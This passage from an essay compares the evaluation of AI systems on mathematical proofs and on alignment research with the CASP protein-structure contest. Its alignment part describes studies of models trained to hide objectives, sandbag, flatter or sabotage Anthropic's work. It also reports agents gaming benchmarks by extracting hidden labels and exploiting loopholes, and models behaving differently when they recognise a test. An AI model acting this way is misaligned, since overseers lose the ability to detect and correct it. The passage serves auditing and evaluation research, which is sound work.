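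*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes the closest thing to a common system, a harness that its developers ran offline on both sets of problems. But the June solutions were already public, so the models may have learned from them. The team also adjusted some settings for each round, and a language model did the October grading. With so few problems and so many differences between the runs, the results can't show which set was harder.

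An anchor would also have helped test October's claim that open-weight systems are much further behind than the four months Epoch AI had estimated in May. First Proof reports that reviewers compared the open-weight system, Humanize, with older models and found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. That would put it at least ten months behind. But the expert reviewers were comparing October's proofs with what they knew of an older model's work. They could have compared the two systems directly if the organisers had run GPT-5.2 Pro on the October problems and mixed its anonymised proofs with the others.

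GPT-5.5 Pro's run in June cost $117, and repeating it in October would presumably have cost about the same. Grading would have been a bigger burden, because ten extra solutions need 20 to 30 more referee reports, about one per referee. The organisers could also mix a few of the previous round's proofs in with the new ones to check whether the referees had become stricter. Those proofs are public, so a referee might recognise one, but few referees will have read them.

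The next round, in the first half of January 2027, will need an anchor even more. ProofCouncil can improve by only one problem on a test of ten. If the organisers keep the same difficulty, several systems may solve every problem, and if they choose harder problems, scores may fall even though the systems have improved. First Proof also plans to test open-weight and closed systems separately, and nobody can measure the gap between them unless both groups receive some of the same problems. Running GPT-6 Astra again with October's prompt and settings would cost about $36. Its score would show whether the new problems are harder, as long as the organisers do not use the model to choose them.

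## How mathematics differs

In CASP, assessors judge a computed structure by comparing it with a laboratory measurement. A mathematical proof needs no measurement, because a competent reader can check whether each step follows from the ones before it. This makes mathematics easier to test than structural biology in some respects and harder in others.

### Correct answers that look nothing alike

Good proofs of a theorem need not resemble each other, whereas good models of a protein do, because they all resemble the measured structure. In First Proof's June round, the problem about random differential equations concerned a quantity that fluctuates at random and gets an extra push wherever it equals zero. The task was to decide whether such a system can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. Jonathan Mattingly, one of the contributors, wrote before the test that several classical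 methods fail here because the push is too irregular. His list included a method based on Girsanov's theorem, a standard tool for comparing random processes. His team used a newer technique that compares the system's behaviour only as time goes to infinity.

ProofCouncil first proved an estimate that controls the irregular push, and an argument based on Girsanov's theorem then worked. Abouzaid and colleagues report that all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless, and that one of its intermediate results is stronger than the corresponding one in the human solution. A grader who relied on the contributors' account of what works would have had reason to distrust a correct proof.

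A problem in algebraic combinatorics had no single right answer. It asked for a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers, meaning a type of object that the numbers count. Three systems gave three different interpretations, none matching the contributors' own, and the referees passed all three. The referees had opinions about which was the most natural, but any program that compared the entries with the reference answer would have failed all three.

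The reference answer can even be incomplete. In the discrete probability problem, several independent events each happen with probability p and have weights that add up to 1. The question was for which p the total weight of the events that happen is at least p with probability at least p. The contributors' proof covers all values of p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed their main idea but proved the inequality for values such as 2/7 and 2/9, which are far outside that range. Neither result contains the other, and the full answer may be as hard to find as a proof of a conjecture open for almost 40 years. First Proof's referees had to judge ProofCouncil's answer against a reference that it improved on in one place and fell short of in another, and they passed it. CASP's assessors never have to make that kind of comparison between a prediction and the measurement.

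### How mistakes hide in a written proof

An error in a proof may be a single word in a long argument, and no program can find it by measuring distances. GPT-5.5 Pro's submission for the equation problem was presented as a complete proof. At the decisive point, it used a theorem that holds for almost all starting conditions as if it held for all of them. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, someone outside the field would have had trouble finding this mistake.

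The referees noticed that the systems often wrote out the routine parts of an argument in great detail and hurried over the hardest step. One system explained that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. None of the four systems passed a problem about matroids (structures that generalise the idea of independence in algebra). GPT-5.5 Pro covered the easy material at length, then dealt with the crucial step in one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments. The contributors had expected something like this, giving an advanced system a 60–70% chance of finding the right construction but only a 40–50% chance of verifying it properly.

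Citations often hid gaps in the proofs. On Larry Guth's problem in metric geometry, GPT-5.5 Pro cited Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth for a theorem practically identical to the one it had to prove, but the paper contains no such statement. Momus invented a definition in another field and cited a paper older than the concept. More subtly, ProofCouncil's matroid proof relied on a "fact" that isn't in the literature. The referees think it is probably true, but after spending a lot of time on it they agreed that proving it would take substantial work.

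Many of these faults are much easier to find than a logical error. Anyone who looks up Proposition 9.1 can see in a few minutes that it is about something else. Organisers could require each system to list every result it borrows, with the exact place in the source, and have an assistant check the list before an expert reads the proof. This check wouldn't catch the theorem that holds only for almost all starting conditions, unless the assistant compared the wording very carefully.

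Other solutions were correct but did not properly credit earlier work. ProofCouncil's solution to the Möbius band problem followed Richard Schwartz's paper line by line in places, without mentioning it. A journal would probably have rejected a human submission for this. Yet the second half of the same solution contained a construction from six triangles that surprised and impressed the referees. In CASP, nobody mistakes a template for the participant's discovery, but in a mathematical benchmark, a referee who knows the literature has to identify which parts of a proof are borrowed. Referees found missing or wrong references in at least eight of GPT-5.5 Pro's ten solutions.

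### What a formal proof guarantees

After Lean's kernel, the small program that checks formal proofs, accepts a proof, a human still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one the mathematician intended.

The Erdős–Straus conjecture shows how easily this can go wrong. It says that for every whole number n above 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different fractions of the form 1/x. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. The conjecture was still open in August 2026. Lean treats whole numbers and fractions as different kinds of object, and when it divides one whole number by another, it rounds the result down. Suppose somebody formalises the conjecture with whole numbers throughout. Then 4/n becomes 0 for every n above 4, and so do 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the equation 4/n = 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 becomes 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. For n = 3 and n = 4, 4/n becomes 1, and 1/1 + 1/2 + 1/3 becomes 1 + 0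 + 0, so the two sides are again equal. Lean would correctly accept these few lines as a complete proof, because the statement as written is true, even though it has nothing to do with the conjecture.

Sometimes the English wording of a problem is ambiguous. Erdős problem 741 involves the density of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. For some sets this share never settles on a value as one counts higher, so mathematicians also use an upper density and a lower density. Adamczewski and Bloom describe how an AI agent disproved one part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open. The answer therefore depends on which density Erdős meant.

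The wrong sequence that spoiled the first stage of a CASP target in 2024 was the same kind of accident. But a laboratory can check a sequence against its records letter by letter, while checking a translation into Lean requires someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean. Jiang and colleagues stress that a translation can pass Lean's checks, and even be provable, and still change the meaning of the original. They mention a program that scores how well a formal statement matches its source, but consider it a way to reduce human review, not replace it.

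One precaution is to have an AI model try to prove each formal statement for a few minutes before the test. If it proves a famous conjecture in a few lines, the translation is probably wrong. This catches only mistakes that make a problem easier, because a problem that a mistake has made impossible looks the same as a hard one.

Systems can also cheat, for example by redefining a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or by adding the conclusion as an assumption. Adamczewski and Bloom use a checker called Comparator, which compares the statement and all its definitions with a trusted copy, rejects extra assumptions, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again in isolation. This protects the trusted copy from tampering, but the copy could still be wrong. Of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 statements, 50 came from Google DeepMind's public library. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed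 those. Epoch AI concedes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may exist.

Requiring formal proof also gives the system under test more work to do. In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled a famous question of Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary language, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't contain yet. A system with the right idea and a limited budget could easily have failed a test that required a Lean proof, so formal benchmarks tend to underestimate mathematical ability, especially in fields that the library covers poorly.

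### Unsolved problems as targets

In mathematics, judges can check a proof without having one of their own, so organisers can use problems nobody has solved. Organisers can arrange the checking in three ways. The first is to choose problems whose solution is an object that a program can test, such as a graph with certain properties. Most open problems don't have solutions of this kind, and if no such object exists, the task is impossible. Adamczewski and Bloom note that another Epoch AI benchmark was built this way, and that the benchmark's own estimate is that 10–40% of its problems have no solution of the required kind. Organisers can also demand a formal proof or have AI models judge an ordinary one.

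*FrontierMath Erdős* requires formal proofs. Bloom chose its problems from the 652 posed by Paul Erdős that were still open, picking ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. A system may prove or disprove each conjecture, so the benchmark can include false ones. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenProblemBench*, instead had four AI models judge solutions to 82 problems from the literature.

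| | *FrontierMath Erdős* | *OpenProblemBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 68 conjectures in mathematics | 46 problems in mathematics, 36 in physics |
| Limit per problem | $300 and 72 hours | 12 hours, no fixed budget |
| Judge | A proof checker | Four AI models, without reference solutions |
| Credit for partial results | None | Three levels |
| Systems tested | 5 | 7 |
| Best score | GPT-6 Astra, 3% | GPT-6 Astra, 14% |

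The two scores for GPT-6 Astra have quite different standing. The 3% represents two theorems that are certainly proved. The 14% is the average opinion of four judges, who accepted 15, 13, 9 and 9 of the model's 82 solutions. Li and colleagues collected 2,296 reviews in all, and no human expert's verdict to compare them with. The four judges were also contestants. Counts worked out from the published percentages show how much this could matter:

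| Judge | Solutions accepted from OpenAI's two models (of 164) | Solutions accepted from the five other models (of 410) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 22 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 19 | 26 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14 | 22 |

OpenAI's judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, accepted more solutions from each of OpenAI's models than the other three judges did, and fewer from every other model. It may have favoured arguments in a familiar style, or it may have been the best judge and found mistakes in weaker proofs that the others missed. Li and colleagues could settle this by asking experts to read the 15 GPT-6 Astra solutions that it accepted. First Proof's referees graded well over twice as many solutions in June. GPT-6 Astra came first under every judge, so its lead is more believable than the figure of 14%.

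The partial credit in *OpenProblemBench* is useful in principle because it can distinguish between systems that solve almost nothing. Judges rated the progress "nontrivial" in 1,252 reviews and a "breakthrough" that removed a central obstacle in 75. But they disagreed about these levels too. Depending on the judge, Kimi K3 was credited with substantial progress on between 56% and 90% of the problems it did not solve.

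Unsolved problems are attractive for evaluation because they have no answer to leak, so a system can even be allowed to search the web. Li and colleagues tested one model, Qwen3.8-Max, with and without search. It solved five problems each way, though not the same five, and made more partial progress with search.

That protection ends when somebody solves the problem. On the benchmark's website, Epoch AI lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, though all had been open less than three months earlier. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. No model Epoch AI had tested by then had training data from after June, so the published solutions can't have affected the scores so far. For later models, it plans to leave out conjectures solved before the model's training data ends. If it removes all 17, the remaining 51 will include none that the original five models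 solved in the official test. All five will then score zero, and nobody will be able to use the reduced set to measure how much better a new model is than GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

A company may also have privately solved a problem that the public believes is open. It could then train its next model on the solution, deliberately or not, before anyone outside hears of it. OpenAI must have had its October proofs for some time before it published them. There is no sign that this affected any score, but the organisers can't rule it out by watching the literature.

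Difficulty is harder to judge for open problems. First Proof's contributors can say how long they needed, but nobody knows whether the solution to an open problem is a short trick or the work of decades. The problems in *OpenProblemBench* range from Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 to questions about a year old. Bloom used to criticise Erdős problems as a benchmark because many of those that AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. His selection is meant to avoid such cases, but he admits that some of the 68 problems may still be easy.

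Low scores are hard to interpret for the same reason, and they depend heavily on the budget. During the official run, GPT-6 Astra also disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931 and called "perhaps my first serious problem". The result doesn't count because it cost $405, which was more than the intended budget. Epoch AI had metered the unreleased model at an older model's prices, which gave it nearly twice that budget. In further attempts with more money and varied settings, the model solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. It solved one in all six attempts and two others in only one attempt out of three. These five solutions required more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 each, compared with roughly $10,000 each in the official run.

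Unsolved problems are therefore useful for testing whether a system can do something new, but they are a poor way to rank today's systems. They also leave room for systems to improve, which is running out on First Proof. An organiser could rank systems on secret solved problems and add a separate category of unsolved ones, with the same budget for every system. A failure on a secret problem is informative because a mathematician has already solved it, while a failure on an unsolved problem reveals little about the system.

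### The objection that solutions are not the point

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal objected to using open problems to measure AI. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published their declaration and explained that they had drafted it within a week because the matter was urgent. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, reports that the declaration came a week after AI solved one of mathematics' biggest open problems. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September.

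The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems. As 刘 (2026) reports in *陶哲轩、邓煜等25位菲尔兹奖得主联合发警告！*, they argue that solving a problem is only a tool and a proxy for the real aim, which is understanding. A famous problem serves as a landmark. In the past, solving one usually required a new idea, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until it could appear in a textbook. If companies compete to produce as many solutions as possible, the number of solutions no longer indicates that anybody has learned something. The medallists also complain that companies rush out results without distilling the new ideas or crediting earlier work, and they worry about students, who develop their abilities by working on problems.

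Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that answers can't be separated from understanding even for people who only want answers, because without it they don't know what to ask. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, begins with a story that fits the medallists' point about students. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. A benchmark would have scored his failed attempt zero, but while making it he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers.

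First Proof's results support the medallists on one point, since the highest grade went to a proof that would teach a reader less than the human one. The referees rated GPT-5.5 Pro's proof of a problem about lattices essentially flawless, and one of them remarked that it followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Similarly, GPT-6 Astra used matrices to disprove the conjecture from 1931, and when Bloom tried to understand the disproof, he reworked it in terms of lattices, which he found more natural. The score recorded the disproof but could not reflect his reworking.

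In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, and that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb. This is true, but somebody has usually understood each part of those proofs. The other respondent, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the aim, but finds it strange that a profession that rewards people for the number of their papers should blame machines for producing results efficiently. His criticism applies more to the institutions than to the original argument, since a bad measure is still bad when universities also use it.

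There is still a good case for measuring solutions. Companies will keep announcing them, and without controlled tests the public will hear only about the successes. Mathematicians also need to know which tools they can trust to prove a lemma. Nobody has yet proposed a test of understanding that is nearly as clear. Perhaps organisers could give one group of graduate students an AI proof and another group the human proof, then see which group does better on a related problem. That would take many students and a lot of time, and the result would depend on how well the proofs were written as much as on their ideas.

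The objection also applies more to some benchmarks than others. First Proof uses modest results that mathematicians have already proved and are about to publish, so a machine that solves one does not take away a landmark. The problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* are landmarks, chosen because many people care about them. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the effect on mathematics will depend on human experts who work out what the solutions mean. Such a benchmark could set aside part of its budget for that work. At $300 an attempt, a run on all 68 problems costs about $20,000, which would also pay several mathematicians to write a proper account of the resulting proofs.

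### Which of CASP's rules still apply

An assessment in mathematics can relax CASP's rule that participants don't judge their own work when the proofs are formal. Lean gives the same result whoever runs the check, so a company may verify its own proof and publish the file for others to test. But the company shouldn't write the formal statement, because it could make a mistake there that works in its favor. Unsolved problems also don't need a common deadline, at least until the first solution appears.

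CASP's limit of five models per target works for proteins because participants can't see which of their models is right. It is almost useless for formal proofs, because a system can run the checker itself, fail ten thousand times, and submit only the proof that passes. Organisers have to limit money or computing power instead, and report how much each solution used.

Ordinary written proofs need more of the expert assessment that CASP already does. CASP's assessors can correct a faulty measurement, but they rarely have to work out what a question meant. The organizers of a mathematical benchmark should have a second expert read every problem before the test and write down what would count as a solution. They should also treat the results as provisional for a few months after publication, because a gap in a proof may go unnoticed until somebody tries to use the theorem, whereas a GDT_TS score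 is the same every time a program calculates it.

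## How alignment research differs

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Some researchers look for faults in trained models, such as a tendency to deceive users. Others change the training to remove a fault, or argue about whether a system is safe enough to release. AI companies hope AI will take over much of this work, and somebody will then have to judge whether it does it well.

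Depending on the task, organisers can get a reference answer by planting a fault in a model and keeping it secret, or by measuring how much a new training method improves a model's behaviour. But nobody has a reference answer for a conceptual argument, or for the overall conclusion that a system is safe.

### Planted faults as blind targets

In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran a blind test with a planted fault (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*). They trained a language model to have a hidden objective and not to reveal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

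The organisers of such a test know the answer because they created it. They don't have to wait for laboratory results or ask a mathematician to delay a paper, and they can make as many targets as they can afford to train. But they lack auditors, because a team that has learned the answer can't take the same test again, and there are too few experts to run it often enough for reliable statistics. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore gave the task to an AI agent, which can start every run with no memory of the last one.

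Their agent could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal computations. A single run found the hidden objective 13% of the time, partly because the agent tended to stick to an early hypothesis. When the researchers pooled the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%. Three out of four human teams found the objective, which seems better, but four teams are too few for a precise comparison. The agent may also do worse on an unfamiliar model, since the researchers had developed it on this one.

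Sheshadri and colleagues wanted many targets instead of one, so they made 56 from copies of an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in four copies, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model to hide it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each target and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and a language model decided whether any guess was right.

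The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool, which had the target continue many varied pieces of text outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0%. A similar tool made the target write the user's side of a conversation. One target, which gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic but treated everyone else normally, invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue by comparing how the target treated staff of different companies. On two of the four versions, it found the behaviour in 14 and 15 of 16 runs, but it rarely found it with conversation alone.

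The results also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of targets, which were trained on documents describing the behaviour, but in only 22.2% on the hardest group, which were trained on example conversations and trained more strongly against revealing the behaviour. An organiser who planted every fault in the same way could therefore make a weak auditor look good.

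AuditBench can't measure how often an auditor raises a false alarm, because every target has a planted behaviour and wrong guesses aren't penalised. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included sound models as well. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and a second team had to say which. To win, the second team had to give each underperforming model a probability of at least 90% and each sound one at most 50%, and support its accusations with understandable evidence. In the first phase, it flagged all three sound models and missed one of the other two. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, but without the sound models the result would have been one success out of two, with no record of the false alarms.

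Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) got a better result with easier targets in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to evade audits, and added two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly, which coin tosses would achieve one time in 32.

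The agent's own reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost it when summarising thousands of them. A benchmark that tested only the agent's final report would have understated how much useful evidence the agent had collected, while one that tested only the human and agent together would have overstated the agent's ability.

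Both sound models misbehaved more often than the version of Claude that Anthropic sells. Treutlein and colleagues note that if the sound models had behaved as well as the commercial one, anyone could have identified the saboteurs from their average scores. The sound models in such a test therefore need the same ordinary flaws as the faulty ones.

### What planted faults leave open

Planted faults may differ from natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small part of a model's internal workings, which may make the fault easier to find than one spread more widely through the model. Planting more faults by the same methods can't show whether natural faults are harder to find. Organisers could also test auditors on faults that arose by accident in earlier models, if the companies that discovered them had kept them secret.

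Even after an auditor finds the planted fault, the model may also have others. Bricken and colleagues ask how auditors could know that they had caught everything. Another of their agents holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced.

Software testers sometimes plant bugs in a program to estimate how many real ones remain, and auditors could try the same calculation. If auditors find 7 of 10 planted faults and 14 natural ones, they may have found about 70% of the natural faults too, which would mean there are about 20 in all and six are still undiscovered. This estimate assumes that natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If they found only 35% of the natural faults, there are 40 in all and 26 remain.

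### Measuring whether a model has improved

When researchers try to improve a model instead of inspecting it, they can often measure the result. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a well-known example, weak-to-strong training. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and their feedback will contain mistakes. To study this problem, Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a small model. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. The larger model could learn to copy the mistakes, or it could use what it had already learned and do better than the small model.

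Their measure is the performance gap recovered. The bottom of the gap is the weak model's own score. The top, or ceiling, is the score of the strong model after training on correct labels. Suppose the weak model scores 60, the ceiling is 90, and the strong model scores 81 after training on the weak model's labels. The share of the gap recovered is

(81 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 21 / 30 = 0.7.

A value of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The measure becomes unreliable when the gap is small. If the ceiling were 62 instead of 90, one extra point would raise the result by 0.5.

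When a model of roughly GPT-2's ability supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap. A training rule that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The approach worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave AI agents a problem of this last kind. Two people first spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. After five more days and 800 combined hours of work, they recovered 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The human result is a modest baseline because the two researchers only tuned existing methods.

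The gains only partly carried over to new tasks. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to judging solutions in mathematics and programming. The best method worked on both, but the other worked on mathematics and failed on programming because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker in programming. The researchers also tried one method in Anthropic's own training system, with Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be noise. They suspect they had not adapted the method well enough, but they also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they were developed on.

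The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often right. On the programming task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also learned some of the hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, and when they closed a loophole the agents found new ones. CASP's participants can't learn the answers from their scores, because they receive no scores until they have submitted their models. But an agent needs some feedback to improve a method, so organisers have to provide practice data and keep separate data for a single final test.

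In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten faults, including deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and inventing claims that a source doesn't support. For each fault, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods and received scores on three to five benchmarks, while another benchmark stayed hidden from them. Each score measured what fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed, much like the "performance gap recovered" metric.

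Chen and colleagues combined these scores with the geometric mean, which for three scores is the cube root of their product. If a method scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0, the ordinary average is 0.53 but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent had to improve on every benchmark to succeed. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Before seeing any results, the agent had to write a short paper explaining the method, which it could not change afterwards.

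For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods that the researchers selected for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This is better evidence of transfer than Wen and colleagues had, although each method was still tested on the same fault as before. Variety in the practice benchmarks seems to have mattered, since agents that optimised a single benchmark found no method whose gains carried over. The researchers excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating, for example because an agent had built training data to imitate a benchmark, but any undetected cheating would still be in the results.

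Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research. On all seven faults the ideas covered, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea. But each person had at most eight hours to develop an idea and never saw a score, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 scored methods, so it was probably partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison. An organiser could make it fair by giving both sides the same number of scored attempts and then comparing their final methods on a benchmark that neither has used.

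The main limit of these tests is that they require correct labels. Burns and colleagues needed them to calculate the ceiling and check their results, and they acknowledge that the labels won't exist when a system does things that people can't evaluate. They also warn that their test may be artificially easy. Large models have already learned from text by people who can do the tasks well, so the weak supervisor only has to bring out an ability that the training data demonstrated. Abilities that no human has may be harder to bring out.

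### Judging arguments and safety cases

Some alignment research, such as arguments about how advanced systems might go wrong, has no planted answer and no result to measure. Safety cases are another example. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. It might combine audits, test results and monitoring plans, and assessors have to decide whether together they justify the conclusion.

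In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about judging alignment research that involves experiments. He compares it with biology and physics, where experiments expose mistakes and experts have often reached agreement. He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He considers the human record of evaluating such work weak, since disagreements in philosophy or about the distant future can last indefinitely. But he adds that philosophers often agree on whether a piece of work is good even when they disagree about its conclusion.

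Other researchers go further and use expert opinion as the reference answer. In a benchmark called LMCA, experts rate arguments on seven dimensions, including strength and correctness, and a model scores well if its ratings match theirs. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* explains that many important alignment questions require weighing complex arguments and have no verifiable answer. Epoch AI reports that four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments. The benchmark's creators used the agreement among these raters to estimate that the highest correlation a model could reach is about 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. Agreement on whole research proposals is lower, at 53% before discussion in Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), *TASTE*.

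In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, argue that experts can't reliably judge such work. They are especially concerned with overall safety assessments, and their argument doesn't assume that the AI wants to mislead anyone. Researchers can't put a dangerous system into a situation where it could do serious harm just to see what happens, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty. Deciding how much this evidence proves takes judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed.

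Training can make the problem worse. If developers reward an AI for research that human reviewers approve of, it learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so its remaining mistakes will mostly be ones they overlook. Later experiments usually correct such errors in physics, but in alignment, a company may release a dangerous system based on a wrong safety case before anyone discovers the error.

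Even correct studies can lead to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose ten studies each support the claim that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, all ten will be misleading only about once in ten million cases. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how the system works, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 5%. An assessor who read the studies one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

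The alignment researcher John Wentworth raised a related objection in the online discussion of Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*. A person can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that a paper is missing something important, but has nothing to check if the reviewer reports that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that this difficulty isn't special to alignment, since a company that asks an AI for better ways to design models also can't tell which good ideas the AI failed to suggest. Wentworth roughly agreed. The consequences still differ, because a missed design idea slows the company's progress somewhat, while a missed flaw in a safety case could lead it to release a dangerous system.

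An example from the same discussion shows how an error can survive repeated measurement. Two published figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal differed by a factor of ten, apparently because one study had instead measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between the cells. Repeating either experiment would give the same number, so somebody first had to question what it measured. Carlsmith pointed out that further experiments could then test that suspicion. Such a test may not be possible for a safety case about an unreleased system.

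The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the evidence for expert agreement comes mostly from single arguments, while Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about combining many of them. Expert agreement is weaker evidence than a measured structure, because experts who share a false assumption will give similar ratings. A correlation of 0.85 shows that the experts apply similar standards, which is the least a benchmark of single arguments needs, but it doesn't show that they are right.

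Organisers can test the judges on cases with known answers. Carlsmith suggests putting deliberate mistakes into philosophical arguments to see whether AI assistance helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose using finished research projects too recent for a model to have seen in training, and problems that only specialists can judge, for which the specialists would supply the reference answers. A few conceptual questions have definite answers. Anthropic has a set of 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory, the study of rational choice, which one specialist mostly wrote and another checked.

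For safety cases, organisers could remove an important piece of evidence or insert a hidden shared assumption, then mix the altered documents with sound ones. If judges miss most of the planted flaws, their approval of a real safety case is weak evidence that it is sound. Catching most of them would be less conclusive, because organisers can plant only flaws they understand, and the most worrying flaws are ones nobody has thought of. Waiting for later evidence, as CAFA does, would help with some predictions, but a company can't wait years to learn whether a system is safe to release.

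### Problems CASP never had

An AI system may behave better when it recognises a test, whereas a protein doesn't change shape because somebody is testing it. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that automated audits were usually easy to tell from real use.

Independent assessors are also harder to find. Most of the studies above came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and the auditor in Treutlein and colleagues' test worked for the company whose models he was auditing. These ties don't make the results wrong, and the company knew things about its models that outsiders could not. But barring everyone with such ties from assessing might leave too few experts, as in CASP's smaller fields. Organisers could instead bar people only from judging their own employer's entries, and pair each company employee with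 somebody from a university or government institute. Planted faults reduce the problem, because comparing a participant's description with a sealed answer takes little expertise and leaves little room for favouritism.

CASP can publish every prediction, but an alignment round might produce material that is unsafe to publish in full, such as a reliable way to get dangerous help from a model in public use, or a method of hiding a fault from auditors. Later models could also learn to recognise the test from the published details. The organisers could publish the rules, all the scores and a general description of each fault, and let a few independent reviewers read the rest. Readers would have to trust those reviewers, so to make that easier the organisers should state how much they withheld and why, and release the withheld material once it is no longer dangerous.

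### An illustrative round

The numbers in this example round are only illustrative. A team that doesn't compete makes twelve models from the same open-weight model and plants one fault in each of eight. The other four are sound, but they receive the same amount of harmless training so that participants can't recognise them by its absence. The team plants half of the faults with documents and half with example conversations, and checks that each fault shows up in the model's behaviour. It then leaves a sealed description of all twelve models with an outside party.

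Participants receive the models in random order and don't know how many are faulty. AI agents work alone in one track, and people can use agents in the other. Everyone has the same time and computing budget. For each model, a participant either reports no planted fault or describes one and provides a conversation that demonstrates it. Allowing only one description per model, instead of the ten guesses in AuditBench, makes it harder to succeed by guessing.

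A correct description earns one point. An accusation against a sound model is a false alarm and costs one point. A missed fault or a wrong description of a faulty model scores zero. A participant should therefore make an accusation only if the chance of describing the fault correctly is greater than the chance that the model is sound. Three imaginary participants might score as follows:

| Participant | Faults found (of 8) | False alarms (of 4) | Score |
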